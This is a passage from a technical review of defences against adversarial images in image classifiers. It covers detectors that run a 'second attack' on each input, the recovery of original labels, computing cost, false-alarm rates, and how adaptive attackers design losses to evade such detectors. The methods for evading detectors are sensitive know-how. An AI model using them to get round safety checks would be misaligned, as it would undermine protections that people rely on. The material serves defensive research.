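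A2D's usual rule would accept such images, and running an attack until it succeeded would take many iterations. Zhao and colleagues instead run two steps of BIM on each image and record the largest output in one hidden layer. They reject the image if this value is above a threshold set with clean images.

On CIFAR-10, A2D's AUROC averaged 0.962 across five backdoor attacks, ranging from 0.910 to 0.996. A method that clusters the network's internal outputs averaged 0.919, even though it had backdoored examples to learn from. For the simplest attack, BadNets, A2D caught 97.4% of backdoored images on CIFAR-10 at a false positive rate of 1%, and 99.4% on a dataset of traffic signs.

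A threshold based on only 100 clean images was less reliable. On the traffic signs, it gave a false positive rate of 3.6% instead of the intended 1%.

This detector passes the clean-only test, but the second attack may contribute little to its performance, because a trigger may produce a large hidden-layer output even without the two steps of BIM.

A mislabelled image has the wrong label in the dataset, usually because a person made a mistake. Here the defender knows both the dataset's label and the classifier's. If p is the probability that the classifier gives to the dataset's label, the score is

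- attack cost + p, if the two labels agree
- p + 1/(attack cost), if they differ.

A low score is a reason to suspect the dataset's label. Suppose the dataset labels an image a frog and the classifier labels it a cat, with p = 0.01. If the second attack takes 50 iterations to change the label "cat", the score is 0.03, and the dataset's label is probably wrong. If it takes only one iteration, the score is 1.01, and the classifier may well be wrong.

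A2D found mislabelled images about as well as CleanLab, which ranks images by the classifier's probabilities. On CIFAR-10, the 300 most suspicious images included 11 confirmed errors with A2D's score and 10 with CleanLab's. The comparison favours CleanLab, because the list of confirmed errors contains only mistakes that CleanLab found and people then checked. Zhao and colleagues also gave 1,000 CIFAR-10 images wrong labels on purpose. Among the 1,000 images each tool ranked most suspicious, 88% of A2D's and 86.1% of CleanLab's were mislabelled.

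Both extensions use attacks to measure how hard a label is to change. Each needed a new score and a new rule, so they do not show that the detector for adversarial images would recognise backdoors or wrong labels without modification.

### Detectors that do not attack the input

Older detectors without a second attack often have the opposite weakness. Wizwand's *Adversarial Attack Detection on CIFAR-10 unknown attack 1.0 (test)*, a page of collected benchmark results, lists detectors that learned from FGSM images and then faced other attacks. These are their AUROCs on a ResNet:

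| Detector | FGSM (seen) | BIM | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.999 | 0.989 | 0.781 | 0.939 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 0.997 | 0.954 | 0.719 | 0.775 |
| Density and uncertainty | 0.835 | 0.162 | 0.768 | 0.563 |

The first two detectors transfer well from FGSM to BIM, another fixed-budget attack, but less well to DeepFool. The density and uncertainty detector ranks most BIM images as less suspicious than clean ones, so it does worse than chance on that attack.

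A2D can rank inputs by iteration count without using any adversarial images. With BIM as the second attack, its AUROC against DeepFool on CIFAR-10 was at least 0.970. This suggests that second attacks have an advantage in detecting unseen minimal-perturbation attacks, though the networks and attack settings differ.

More recent designers have tried to avoid relying on particular attacks. *Pulling Back the Curtain* (2025) presents U-CAN, which attaches small networks to selected layers of a trained classifier and trains them without examples labelled as attacks.

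Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery*, instead generate a wide range of artificial attacks for training. They subtract clean images from their FGSM versions, fit a multivariate normal distribution to the resulting noise, and randomly shift that distribution for each batch of training images. They then restrict the sampled noise to small, detailed or eye-catching parts of the image, because attacks made with generative models tend to concentrate their changes there. Finally, they add this noise to half of the clean images in each batch and train an ordinary network to tell the two halves apart.

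According to their theory, the shifted curves eventually cover the noise of all attacks under the same distance measure. This depends on adversarial noise following a bell curve, which is questionable even for FGSM, since FGSM changes nearly every pixel by exactly +ε or −ε. The training may still work if the artificial noise is varied enough.

On ImageNet, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.993 against MIM, which Wang and colleagues call MIFGSM. The detector therefore passes a cross-attack test, but MIM is closely related to FGSM, the attack that supplied the noise. Wang and colleagues also report strong results on images from generative models and on physical attacks. These tests cover a much broader range of new kinds of input than Zhao and colleagues' test, which used a stand-in network on MNIST.

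*FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) computes 51 numbers from each image, mostly statistics about frequencies and brightness gradients between neighbouring pixels, and passes them to a small classifier. It uses no large network. When trained and tested on the same attack, the detector had an accuracy between 97.8% and 99.75%. When tested across attacks, using FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and a ready-made collection of adversarial images called DAmageNet, its accuracy was between 86.17% and 99.6%. The detector therefore passes the cross-attack test, though its accuracy drops noticeably in the worst case.

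The Carlini-Wagner result is surprising because Li and colleagues' pixel network did no better than chance on such images. Either the 51 features capture something that the network did not, or the attacks in the two experiments changed the images by very different amounts.

The published figures also don't show whether detectors that use a second attack are better overall than those that don't. Wang and colleagues' AUROC of 0.993 for MIM can't be compared directly with Zhou and Patel's detection rates of 4.7% to 93.8% for the same attack on ImageNet, because Zhou and Patel trained on 50 images, kept the false positive rate at 2% or less, and counted attacked images even when the classifier still labelled them correctly. A fair comparison would need the same classifier, the same attacked images and the same false positive rate.

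## Can the second attack also recover the original label?

If a self-driving car's detector rejects a tampered stop sign, the car still hasn't identified it as a stop sign and may not stop. Morimoto and colleagues use this example to argue that some systems need the original label as well as an alarm. The second attack already changes the image's label, often back to the original one. The return rate is the share of adversarial images whose original label is restored this way.

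### Why crossing the nearest boundary often leads back

With two classes, any second attack that changes the label restores the original, because there is only one other label. With more classes, the result depends on which boundary the second attack crosses.

Suppose three classes lie along a line, with A below 0, B between 0 and 3, and C above 3. The clean input is at −2, so its label is A. A minimal-perturbation attack moves it to 0.01, where the boundary with A is 0.01 away and the boundary with C is 2.99 away. The smallest change that flips the label again leads back to A, so the second attack recovers the original label. If the attacker continues to 2, C is closer than A, and the second attack produces C, which is neither the original label nor the attacker's.

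Real images can be perturbed in many more directions, and a minimal-perturbation attack may end near a corner where three classes meet. Rottmann and colleagues prove that the second attack stays close to the point where the first attack would have converged, but that small area may also include part of a third class. They therefore don't guarantee that the second attack returns to the original class when there are more than two classes.

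As a baseline, guessing at random among the other nine classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 would recover the original label 11.1% of the time, compared with about 0.1% on ImageNet.

### Measured return rates

Worzyk and Kramer counted returns in their 2018 experiment. These are the rates on MNIST, with the first attack in the columns and the second in the rows:

| Second attack | BIM | Carlini-Wagner | FGSM | JSMA | Virtual adversarial |
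|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BIM | 20.5% | 99.5% | 91.9% | 79.3% | 63.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 19.5% | 99.6% | 96.7% | 70.8% | 65.5% |
| FGSM | 22.1% | 99.6% | 97.4% | 74.2% | 68.9% |
| JSMA | 10.6% | 10.9% | 9.9% | 12.0% | 10.6% |
| Virtual adversarial | 5.0% | 54.3% | 48.1% | 44.6% | 36.8% |

Adversarial images made with Carlini-Wagner return to their original label almost every time if the second attack is BIM, FGSM or Carlini-Wagner. JSMA as the second attack recovers the label no more often than guessing, which a random choice of target class would explain.

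A second attack rarely returns BIM images to their original label. The average rate across second attacks was 15.5% on MNIST, 0.26% on CIFAR-10 and 0.91% on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, however, FGSM as the second attack needed smaller changes for BIM images than for clean ones, so the BIM images were relatively close to a boundary, but hardly ever to the one with their original class. A second attack can therefore help to detect an adversarial image even when it doesn't recover the original label.

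Rottmann and colleagues obtained much higher recovery rates using Carlini-Wagner for both attacks. When both attacks minimised the L2 size of the change, 99.94% of images returned to their original label on CIFAR-10 (4,997 of 5,000) and 97.20% on ImageNet (486 of 500). The L0 and L∞ versions gave rates between 97.6% and 100%. In a separate CIFAR-10 test with 1,024 iterations of the first attack, five images failed to return, of which three kept the wrong label and two moved to a third class.

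### Correcting the images that a detector flags

Morimoto and colleagues turn this into a correction method that works with any detector. It receives only flagged images and treats all of them as adversarial:

1. Classify the flagged image and assume that its label is wrong.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for that label.
3. Change the image in the direction that makes the label less probable.
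4. Continue until the label changes, and report the new label as the original one.

The method needs no training. It was tested with three choices of second attack: BIM, DeepFool, and, as in Worzyk and Kramer, FGSM with an ε that increases until the label changes.

They tested seven first attacks on three datasets, with 1,000 images for each combination. The classifier had labelled every image correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. With FGSM as the second attack, the return rates were:

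| First attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FGSM | 99.9% | 99.2% | 92.6% |
| BIM | 99.9% | 100% | 99.1% |
| DeepFool | 97.8% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 100% | 99.4% |
| JSMA | 99.3% | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| LocalSearch | 93.8% | 91.1% | 98.1% |
| HopSkipJump | 100% | 100% | 99.7% |

The other two second attacks gave similar results. In a test on spoken commands, a second attack returned at least 97.9% of recordings to their original label for each of the five first attacks tested.

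The rates for BIM probably differ from those of Worzyk and Kramer because the BIM images were very different. On CIFAR-10, Morimoto and colleagues' first attack changed the images by an average L2 distance of 0.27, and a second BIM attack changed the label again with a distance of only 0.0008, so the first attack had evidently stopped just past the decision boundary. The same holds for FGSM, where the distances were 1.14 and 0.005. These results are therefore weak evidence about fixed-budget attacks that continue deep into the wrong class.

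The second attack can recover the original label without undoing the first attack's change. Morimoto and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare the direction of the second change with the exact reverse of the first. With DeepFool as the second attack on CIFAR-10, the similarity was 0.978 for Carlini-Wagner images but only 0.008 for LocalSearch images, which means the two changes were almost at right angles. The second attack still restored the original label for 91.3% of the LocalSearch images.

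Targeted attacks are harder to correct. On CIFAR-10, with FGSM as both attacks, the second attack returned 95.7% of images to their original label when the first had aimed for the second most probable class. The rate fell to 27.0% for the third most probable class and 12.2% for the fifth, which is barely better than guessing. From the second class to the fifth, the average size of the first change grew from 1.06 to 9.18, because FGSM moves in a straight line and may have to move far to reach an improbable class. With Carlini-Wagner images aimed at the fifth class, 87.7% still returned to their original label. In the failures that Morimoto and colleagues examined, either another class lay between the wrong class and the original, or the gradient pointed towards the wrong neighbouring class.

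Morimoto and colleagues also compared their method with other ways of correcting labels. A method by Kao and colleagues finds the parts of an image that most influenced the classifier and modifies or removes them. On CIFAR-10, it corrected the labels of 58.1% of FGSM images and 93.6% of Carlini-Wagner images, compared with 99.0% and 100% for the second attack. A denoising network corrected 45.5% and 73.1%, and JPEG compression 9.3% and 40.4%. Morimoto and colleagues copied the competitors' figures from the earlier paper, which used different test images and network weights, so small differences mean little.

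Another baseline added random noise to 25 copies of each image and took a majority vote on the label. With a well-chosen amount of noise, the vote corrected 98.8% of BIM images and 97.3% of DeepFool images on ImageNet. If the boundary were flat, at most about half of the copies should return to the original label. Morimoto and colleagues infer that these images lie in narrow bulges of the wrong class that stick out into the original one, so moving in most directions restores the original label. The vote did much worse on LocalSearch images, correcting at most 42.1% on ImageNet. The best amount of noise also varied with the dataset and the attack.

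### Correcting every image without a detector

Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense*, do without a detector. (They are a different team from the one behind the direction-based detector.) Their method, Hedge Defense, changes every incoming image before classifying it. It is meant for classifiers hardened by training on adversarial examples. For CIFAR-10, the procedure is:

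1. Add random noise of up to 8 brightness levels out of 255 to each pixel.
2. Compute the loss for every possible class and add up these losses.
3. Move each pixel by 4 levels in the direction that increases the sum, but stay within 8 levels of the incoming image.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been 20 moves, then classify the result.

An ordinary second attack increases only the loss for the predicted label. Hedge Defense attacks all classes at once, on the assumption that adversarial training has made the correct class harder to attack than the others. Wu and colleagues tested this assumption by estimating how steeply each class's score changes around an image. The true class's score generally changed less steeply than the wrong class's when the defence corrected a label, and more steeply when it replaced a correct label with a wrong one.

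The paper also explains the method with a two-class example, but this is less convincing because it uses raw scores instead of softmax probabilities. With two softmax probabilities, the sum of the losses is lowest on the decision boundary. Increasing this sum pushes an image further from the boundary on the side where it already lies, which would make a wrong label harder to change.

The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images labelled correctly with and without Hedge Defense. The hardened classifier is the strongest tested, and all attacks had a budget of 8 levels. FAB is related to DeepFool, and Square is a black-box attack that usually stops at its first success.

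| First attack | Ordinary, without | Ordinary, with | Hardened, without | Hardened, with |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 94.78 | 91.50 | 91.10 | 90.62 |
| PGD | 0.00 | 0.00 | 69.16 | 71.43 |
| AutoAttack | 0.00 | 1.25 | 66.16 | 72.66 |
| Square | 0.39 | 56.37 | 71.76 | 83.30 |
| DeepFool | 0.83 | 74.71 | 71.23 | 79.64 |
| FAB | 0.04 | 84.29 | 66.70 | 82.28 |

On the ordinary classifier, Hedge Defense restores most labels after FAB or DeepFool and none after PGD, as expected from the geometric argument, but random noise alone does about as well. On the hardened classifier, Hedge Defense recovers about 64% of the accuracy lost to FAB, 26% of that lost to AutoAttack and 10% of that lost to PGD. On ImageNet, it raises a hardened network's accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack from 33.18% to 38.54%.

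These attacks targeted only the classifier. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) attacked a hardened classifier together with Hedge Defense. The defended classifier's accuracy was 61.0%, compared with 63.0% for the same classifier under attack without the defence.

### What correction does to clean images

Running the second attack on a correctly labelled clean image until the label changes creates a new adversarial example. The method of Morimoto and colleagues therefore assigns a wrong label whenever such an image triggers a false alarm, while a plain detector would only reject the image.

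They measured this by combining their method with A2D's z-score detector. On CIFAR-10, with BIM as the second attack for both detection and correction, the detector caught 94.0% of adversarial images on average, and 88.8% ended up with the correct label. But only 86.6% of clean images kept their correct label. If the classifier alone labels every clean image correctly and every adversarial one wrongly, the combination improves overall accuracy only when more than about 13% of incoming images are adversarial.

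An experiment by Wu and colleagues shows that attacking every image's predicted label can remove more correct labels than it restores, even on a hardened classifier. PGD changed the labels of 2,908 of the 8,492 CIFAR-10 images that the classifier had labelled correctly. A second attack on those 2,908 restored the original labels of 1,928, or 66%. But it also changed the labels of 2,551 of the 5,584 images that had withstood PGD. Applied to all 8,492 images, the second attack would have reduced the number of correct labels from 5,584 to 4,961.

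Hedge Defense does less damage because it doesn't try to change the predicted label. On the strongest hardened classifier, it lowered accuracy on clean images by only about half a percentage point. Wu and colleagues found that the number of correct labels it made wrong depended mainly on how far the defence could change the image, and very little on how far the attacker could.

More recent methods for CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them with text descriptions, decide how strongly to correct each image. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, use a second attack that moves the image as far as possible from its original position in CLIP's internal representation. First they add random noise and measure how far this alone moves the image, relative to the length of its original representation:

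τ = ‖f(x + n) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖.

Here f(x) is CLIP's representation of the image x, and n is the noise. If τ is at least 0.2, they treat the image as clean. Otherwise, they run the second attack, usually for two steps. The rule relies on small noise moving the representations of adversarial images less than those of clean images. Most noise-based detectors rely on the opposite.

Kim and Um (2026), in *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, argue that an all-or-nothing rule cannot adapt to the strength of the first attack. They make several altered copies of each image, for example by blurring it or shifting its colours, and run a second attack on the original and each copy. To estimate the damage, they alter each version once more and measure how far its representation moves. They multiply the second attack's change by a weight between 0 and 1 that rises with this movement, so images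 that look clean change little. Finally, they average the classification scores of all versions.

On Caltech101, a collection of object photographs, Xing and colleagues' method has 90.5% accuracy on clean images, and Kim and Um's has 90.9%. After a one-step PGD attack, the figures are 78.8% and 82.0%. After 100 steps with four times the budget, they are 26.3% and 80.6%. The adjustable weight may not account for all of this difference, since Kim and Um also average over several versions of each image.

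## What does the check cost in computing time and false alarms?

A detector that runs a second attack on every incoming image needs extra computing time, and it also rejects some clean images that fall on the wrong side of its threshold. In most uses, nearly all incoming images are clean, so they account for most of the extra computing time as well as the false alarms.

### Computing time per image

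Zhao and colleagues counted how many queries to the classifier A2D's second attacks needed, and Zhao and colleagues later added the average time per iteration. The table multiplies the two to estimate the time for a clean image:

| Dataset and second attack | Queries, adversarial | Queries, clean | Time per iteration | Time per clean image | Adversarial images caught | False positives |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
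| CIFAR-10, BIM | 14 | 65 | 16 ms | 1.0 s | 93.0% | up to 26% |
| CIFAR-10, JSMA | 6 | 33 | 23 ms | 0.8 s | 92.6% | up to 26% |
| CIFAR-10, Boundary Attack | 252 | 744 | 43 ms | 32 s | 87.7% | up to 26% |
| ImageNet, BIM | 1 | 4 | 18 ms | 0.07 s | 95.2% | 10.4% |
| ImageNet, JSMA | 6 | 67 | 24 ms | 1.6 s | 95.4% | 11.4% |
| ImageNet, Boundary Attack | 143 | 451 | 97 ms | 44 s | 93.9% | 12.0% |

The false positive rates on CIFAR-10 are high because Zhao and colleagues matched them to those of an older detector that accepted only 74% of clean images.

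Each iteration of BIM or JSMA takes one forward pass through the network to compute the scores and one backward pass to compute the gradient. Ordinary classification takes a single forward pass. Checking a clean CIFAR-10 image with BIM therefore takes about 65 times as many forward passes as classifying it, plus 65 backward passes.

BIM needs far fewer steps on ImageNet, probably because its images have many more pixels, so the same change to each pixel shifts the scores further.

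Other ways of measuring the distance to the boundary are much slower. A CLEVER score on CIFAR-10 takes about 1,150 seconds, roughly 1,100 times as long as BIM on a clean image. The version of CLEVER that measures the distance to one chosen class still took 128 seconds. Rottmann and colleagues used 1,000 iterations for their second attack, which would take 16 seconds at BIM's speed on CIFAR-10.

The older detector in Zhao and colleagues' comparison makes slightly altered copies of the classifier and counts how often their labels differ. It needed 376 queries of 79 milliseconds each for a clean CIFAR-10 image, or about 30 seconds. Much of this time may go into loading the copies, since loading took 3 of the 3.6 milliseconds per query on MNIST.

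### Why clean images cost most, and how a cap helps

Clean images take more queries to check than adversarial ones because the second attack has to move them further to change their labels. The detector relies on this same difference. If one image in 1,000 is adversarial, BIM averages 64.9 queries per image on CIFAR-10, almost the same as for clean images alone. Checking a million images one at a time would take about 12 days.

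Capping the number of attack iterations reduces this cost without changing which images the detector accepts. For BIM on CIFAR-10, the threshold was 35 iterations. An image that still has its original label at that point will pass however long the attack continues, so the detector can stop and accept it. Each image then takes at most 0.56 seconds, and the average for clean images falls from 65 iterations to at most 35. A lower threshold saves more time and rejects fewer clean images.

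The defender still needs uncapped counts to set the threshold, because the z-score rule uses their mean and standard deviation. Getting these counts for 1,000 clean CIFAR-10 images with BIM takes about 17 minutes, and the defender only has to do it once per classifier.

Running all four second attacks on a clean CIFAR-10 image takes about 36 seconds without caps, and the Boundary Attack accounts for 89% of that time. Because the combined z-score detector needs two alarms to reject an image, the defender can run the other three attacks first and run the Boundary Attack only if exactly one of them raises an alarm.

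### What access the detector needs

BIM and JSMA need the classifier's scores and gradients, but not its weights. The classifier's owner could provide the scores and gradients through an interface and let someone else run the detector. The Boundary Attack needs only the predicted labels, so the owner would reveal less about the classifier.

Using labels alone makes detection slower and usually less accurate. With the z-score rule and a single second attack, Zhao and colleagues report these average accuracies:

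| Second attack | Access needed | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BIM | scores and gradients | 98.56% | 87.23% | 94.08% |
| Boundary Attack | labels only | 82.18% | 75.98% | 92.68% |

On CIFAR-10, the label-only detector scores below the 80% that a detector would get by rejecting every image. On ImageNet, it loses little accuracy but takes about 600 times as long as BIM on a clean image.

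A defender who can see the model's scores but not its gradients could use an attack such as LocalSearch. However, Zhao and colleagues dropped LocalSearch early and report no detection accuracy for this kind of access.

### Which clean images cause false alarms

The detector rejects clean images that lie close to the decision boundary. Some are ambiguous to people as well, such as a handwritten digit that could be a 4 or a 9. Others are clear to people, but the classifier has not learned to separate them well from another class.

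A weak classifier has many clean images that are easy to attack. On the CIFAR-10 network with 80.3% accuracy, Zhao and colleagues found that the robustness of most clean images was near the low end of the range, with a long tail of resistant images. They suggest that the need for a good classifier may be one reason for the detector's mistakes, but they do not consider it a severe restriction because developers want a good classifier anyway.

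The reported false positive rates on ImageNet are probably lower than they would be in real use, because the tests included only clean images that the classifier had labelled correctly. The classifier mislabels 22.6% of ImageNet images. If the detector rejected 10% of the correctly labelled images and, say, 30% of the others, its overall false positive rate would be 14.5%. Some of the extra alarms would be useful, since they would stop a wrong label from being used.

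A change in the incoming images can cause many more false alarms. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) measured this for a detector that looks for inconsistencies between a network's layers. They set its threshold to give a 5% false positive rate on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Changes in brightness and contrast left the rate close to 5%, but Gaussian noise raised it to 35.0% and pixelation to 78.8%. Setting a new threshold on images with the same noise or pixelation brought the rate back to about 5%. A2D could have the same problem, because its threshold also depends on a sample of clean images.

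The size of that sample also affects how much the false positive rate varies. Yun and colleagues found that the rate had a standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points across samples of 100 clean images, and 0.6 points across samples of 1,000, the number A2D uses.

### When attacks are rare

A false positive rate of 10% may sound tolerable, but if few images are adversarial, almost all alarms are false. Let π be the share of incoming images that are adversarial, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. The share of alarms that are real is

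πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

Suppose that one image in 1,000 is adversarial, and that the detector catches 95% of adversarial images and wrongly rejects 10% of clean ones. This is close to A2D's performance on ImageNet with BIM. Among 100,000 images:

- 100 are adversarial, and the detector catches 95 of them.
- 99,900 are clean, and the detector rejects 9,990 of them.

Only 95 of the 10,085 alarms, about 1%, are real. If one image in ten were adversarial, 51% of the same detector's alarms would be real.

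If one image in 1,000 is adversarial, a set of 100,000 images contains 99,900 clean ones. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly reject only 95 of these. That is a false positive rate of 0.095%, about a hundredth of the original rate.

A stricter threshold lowers the false positive rate but also the detection rate. On MNIST, Zhao and colleagues moved the combined detector's z-score threshold from −1.28 to −2. False positives fell from 5.2% to 1.2%, and detection fell from 98.7% to 86.0%. If one image in 1,000 were adversarial, the share of alarms that are real would rise only from 1.9% to 6.7%.

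If the counts follow a bell curve, a false positive rate of 0.095% requires a threshold about 3.1 standard deviations below the mean. That threshold is below zero iterations if the standard deviation is more than about a third of the mean. BIM needs so few iterations on ImageNet that its threshold there is already only two, so a defender who wants fewer false alarms has little room to lower it. Smaller steps would give finer counts but require more queries.

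Confirming such a low rate also takes many clean images. A detector that rejects none of 1,000 clean images could plausibly still have a false positive rate as high as 0.3%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.095% takes about 3,150 clean images with no false alarms.

Yun and colleagues' results also help show when a detector is worth using. Their CIFAR-10 classifier alone labelled 92.49% of clean images and 25.75% of FGSM images correctly. With the detector set to a false positive rate of 1%, the system handled 91.77% of clean images and 71.43% of FGSM images correctly, counting a rejected clean image as an error and a rejected adversarial image as a success. If all errors are equally bad, the detector improves the overall result only when more than about 1.6% of images are adversarial. If a missed attack does much more harm than a rejected clean image, the detector is worth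 using even when attacks are rarer.

### Detectors designed to be cheap

Yun and colleagues designed their detector to add little computation. One part uses small networks to reconstruct earlier layers' outputs from the output of the last layer before the scores. These networks learn from clean images, so a large reconstruction error at a few layers suggests an attack. The other part applies a few learned transformations to the image and compares the change in the classifier's output with the change in its internal layers.

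Checking an image with one to six transformations takes two to seven runs of the classifier and no backward pass. BIM needs an average of 65 forward and 65 backward passes for a clean CIFAR-10 image, or at most 35 of each with the cap. The layer detector uses about 0.49 billion arithmetic operations per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 0.72 billion for BEYOND, a detector that relies on a large external network.

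However, unlike A2D, it requires the defender to train extra networks for each classifier and to have access to the classifier's internal layers. In the main CIFAR-10 test, these networks have 1.49 times as many parameters as the classifier, though a version with 0.24 times as many did almost as well in a test on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

*A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* (Corbino, 2026) presents a detector that needs no training or access to the classifier. It measures how sharply brightness changes between neighbouring pixels, adds up the squares of these changes, and divides the total by the sum of the squared pixel values. FGSM and PGD add fine noise across the whole image, which raises this ratio. The computing time grows in proportion to the number of pixels, and the threshold is set using clean images.

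Corbino tested the detector on a single photograph of peppers, which is not enough to estimate a false positive rate. With a budget of 16 brightness levels out of 255, FGSM raised the ratio to between 4.1 and 5.0 times its clean value, and PGD raised it to between 1.9 and 2.2 times. Clean images with a lot of fine detail, such as pictures of grass or gravel, may also have high ratios.

This detector would probably also miss attacks that make very small changes, although a second attack often detects them well. The noise raises the ratio in proportion to the square of its strength. If the noise is unrelated to the image, noise a tenth as strong as FGSM's would raise the ratio by only about 3%. A second attack could still reveal that the image lies just across the boundary.

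A detector that avoids a second attack can still be slower than one that runs it. The detector in *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) uses a single forward pass through a network and takes 0.12 seconds per image. A2D with BIM takes about 0.07 seconds for a clean ImageNet image, although the two figures may come from different hardware.

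## Why do some detectors distrust images that resist a second attack?

A2D accepts every image that takes many steps to attack. Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, instead reject an image if the second attack needs too many steps. Almost every clean image has a wrong class close by, which is why attacks succeed. If an image has no wrong class close by, they reason, someone has probably altered it.

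### Close to the boundary and stable under noise

The reversed rule relies on two properties of clean images that seem to contradict each other. Clean images lie close to a decision boundary, but random noise rarely changes their labels. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, notes that DeepFool's experiments found the first property in almost all test images. Yu and colleagues also cite theoretical work arguing that it must hold for any classifier with high-dimensional inputs.

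Both can be true because random noise has to be much larger than an adversarial change to reach the boundary, as Fawzi and colleagues proved in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015). In their linear example with 2,500 dimensions, the noise has to be at least 15 times as large.

### The noise test and the step test

Yu and colleagues check each property separately. For the noise test, they add Gaussian noise ε to the image x and measure how much the classifier's probabilities h change:

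Δ = ‖h(x) − h(x + ε)‖₁.

Δ is the sum of the absolute changes in predicted probability over all classes. If the noise lowers the probability of "cat" from 0.9 to 0.6 and raises that of "dog" from 0.1 to 0.4, Δ is 0.6. On ImageNet, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, or about 25 brightness levels out of 255. This strength was chosen because it barely affects predictions for clean images.

For the step test, they run PGD on the image and count the steps until the label changes. They do this twice:

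- Kₜ is the number of steps to reach a particular wrong class, which they choose at random.
- Kᵤ is the number of steps to reach any other class.

On ImageNet, the attack for Kₜ uses a step size of 0.005, may change each pixel value by at most 0.03, and stops after 200 steps. The attack for Kᵤ uses a step size of 0.2 and can run for up to 1,000 steps. It needs these looser settings because the classifier often assigns such high confidence to a clean image's label that the gradient is tiny.

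The detector rejects an image if Δ, Kₜ or Kᵤ is above its threshold. A clean image should pass all three tests, because it is stable in most directions but has a boundary nearby in a few.

### Why passing one test makes it harder to pass the other

An adversarial image just past the boundary passes the step test, because a short attack can move it back. But it fails the noise test, because random noise often moves it back too. To pass the noise test, the attacker has to move the image deeper into the wrong class. The boundary is then further away, so the second attack needs more steps and the image may fail the step test.

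If the boundary were flat, however, an attacker could pass both tests. Suppose an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 pixel values lies 0.3 past a flat boundary, measured by L2 distance. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 typically moves it only about 0.1 towards or away from the boundary, so it keeps its label in all but about one of every 700 draws. A single attack step that changes every pixel value by 0.005 typically moves it about 1.5 towards the boundary, which is more than enough to flip the label, so the image is also very easy to attack.

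The conflict must therefore have another cause. Real decision boundaries curve, and the noise test reacts to changes in probability even when the label stays the same. The step test for Kₜ also targets a random class, which may be much further away than the original one. Yu and colleagues call the criteria "mutually exclusive" for an attacker, but their evidence is experimental.

### How the measurements change during an attack

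They first attacked a ResNet-101 network on 1,000 ImageNet images and tracked Δ and Kₜ for up to 400 steps of the first attack. One attacker didn't know about the detector and only tried to produce a wrong label. The other also tried to keep Δ small by averaging over many random draws of noise.

Both attackers aimed to swap the probabilities of the original and target classes instead of raising the target's probability to 100%. An example with such an extreme probability would react more to noise and be easier to detect.

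The two attacks had opposite results:

- For the detector-unaware attacker, Δ stayed high throughout, and the noise test alone separated adversarial images from clean ones perfectly. The step test was no help, because both kinds of image needed similarly few steps.
- For the attacker who tried to pass the noise test, Δ began to overlap with the values for clean images after about 100 steps and later fell below them. Kₜ started to rise at about the same point. After 400 steps, the middle 40% of adversarial images had almost no overlap in Kₜ with the middle 40% of clean ones.

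The noise test therefore catches images near the boundary, and the step test catches those that the attacker has moved away from the boundary to evade the noise test.

### Attacks on both tests at once

In the main experiment, the attacker knew about every test and minimised

L* = λL₁ + L₂ + L₃ + L₄.

L₁ is small when the classifier gives the image the wrong label the attacker wants, and L₂ is small when noise has little effect. L₃ is small when a single gradient step could move the image to a randomly chosen class, so minimizing it should keep Kₜ low. L₄ is small when a single step away from the current class would change the image's label, so minimizing it should keep Kᵤ low. The weight λ was 2 on ImageNet, which was enough for nearly every attack to fool the classifier.

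The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 0.1, or about 25 brightness levels, which often visibly distorted the image. The table gives the share of adversarial images caught on ResNet-101 at a false positive rate of 20%. "PGD" and "Carlini-Wagner" refer to the loss function used for L₁, and the learning rate sets the size of the attacker's steps.

| First attack | Learning rate | Noise test | Steps to a chosen class | Steps to any class | All three |
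|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PGD | 0.01 | 58.5% | 20.5% | 0.1% | 49.4% |
| PGD | 0.03 | 13.2% | 64.9% | 0.1% | 49.0% |
| PGD | 0.1 | 6.6% | 72.4% | 0.2% | 61.2% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.01 | 68.2% | 43.6% | 15.4% | 68.8% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.03 | 10.3% | 80.0% | 4.2% | 71.8% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.1 | 6.8% | 88.2% | 3.9% | 80.9% |

In the worst case, the full detector caught 49.0% of adversarial images. Rejecting images at random would have caught 20%. Feature Squeezing, an earlier detector that compares the classifier's outputs before and after smoothing or simplifying the image, caught 0.3% and 0% when the attacker adapted to it in the same way. At a false positive rate of 10%, the full detector's worst case fell to 26.4%.

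The learning rate determines which test the attacker fails. With small steps, the noise test catches most of the images. With larger steps, the attacker gets past the noise test, but the test that counts steps to a chosen class catches between 65% and 88% of the images. The loss terms followed the same pattern during the PGD attack. After 50 steps, the noise term had returned to its low starting value, while L₃ was still high.

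Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) later circumvented this detector and twelve other defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. The 49% is therefore the detection rate against one particular attack, and a better attack can lower it.

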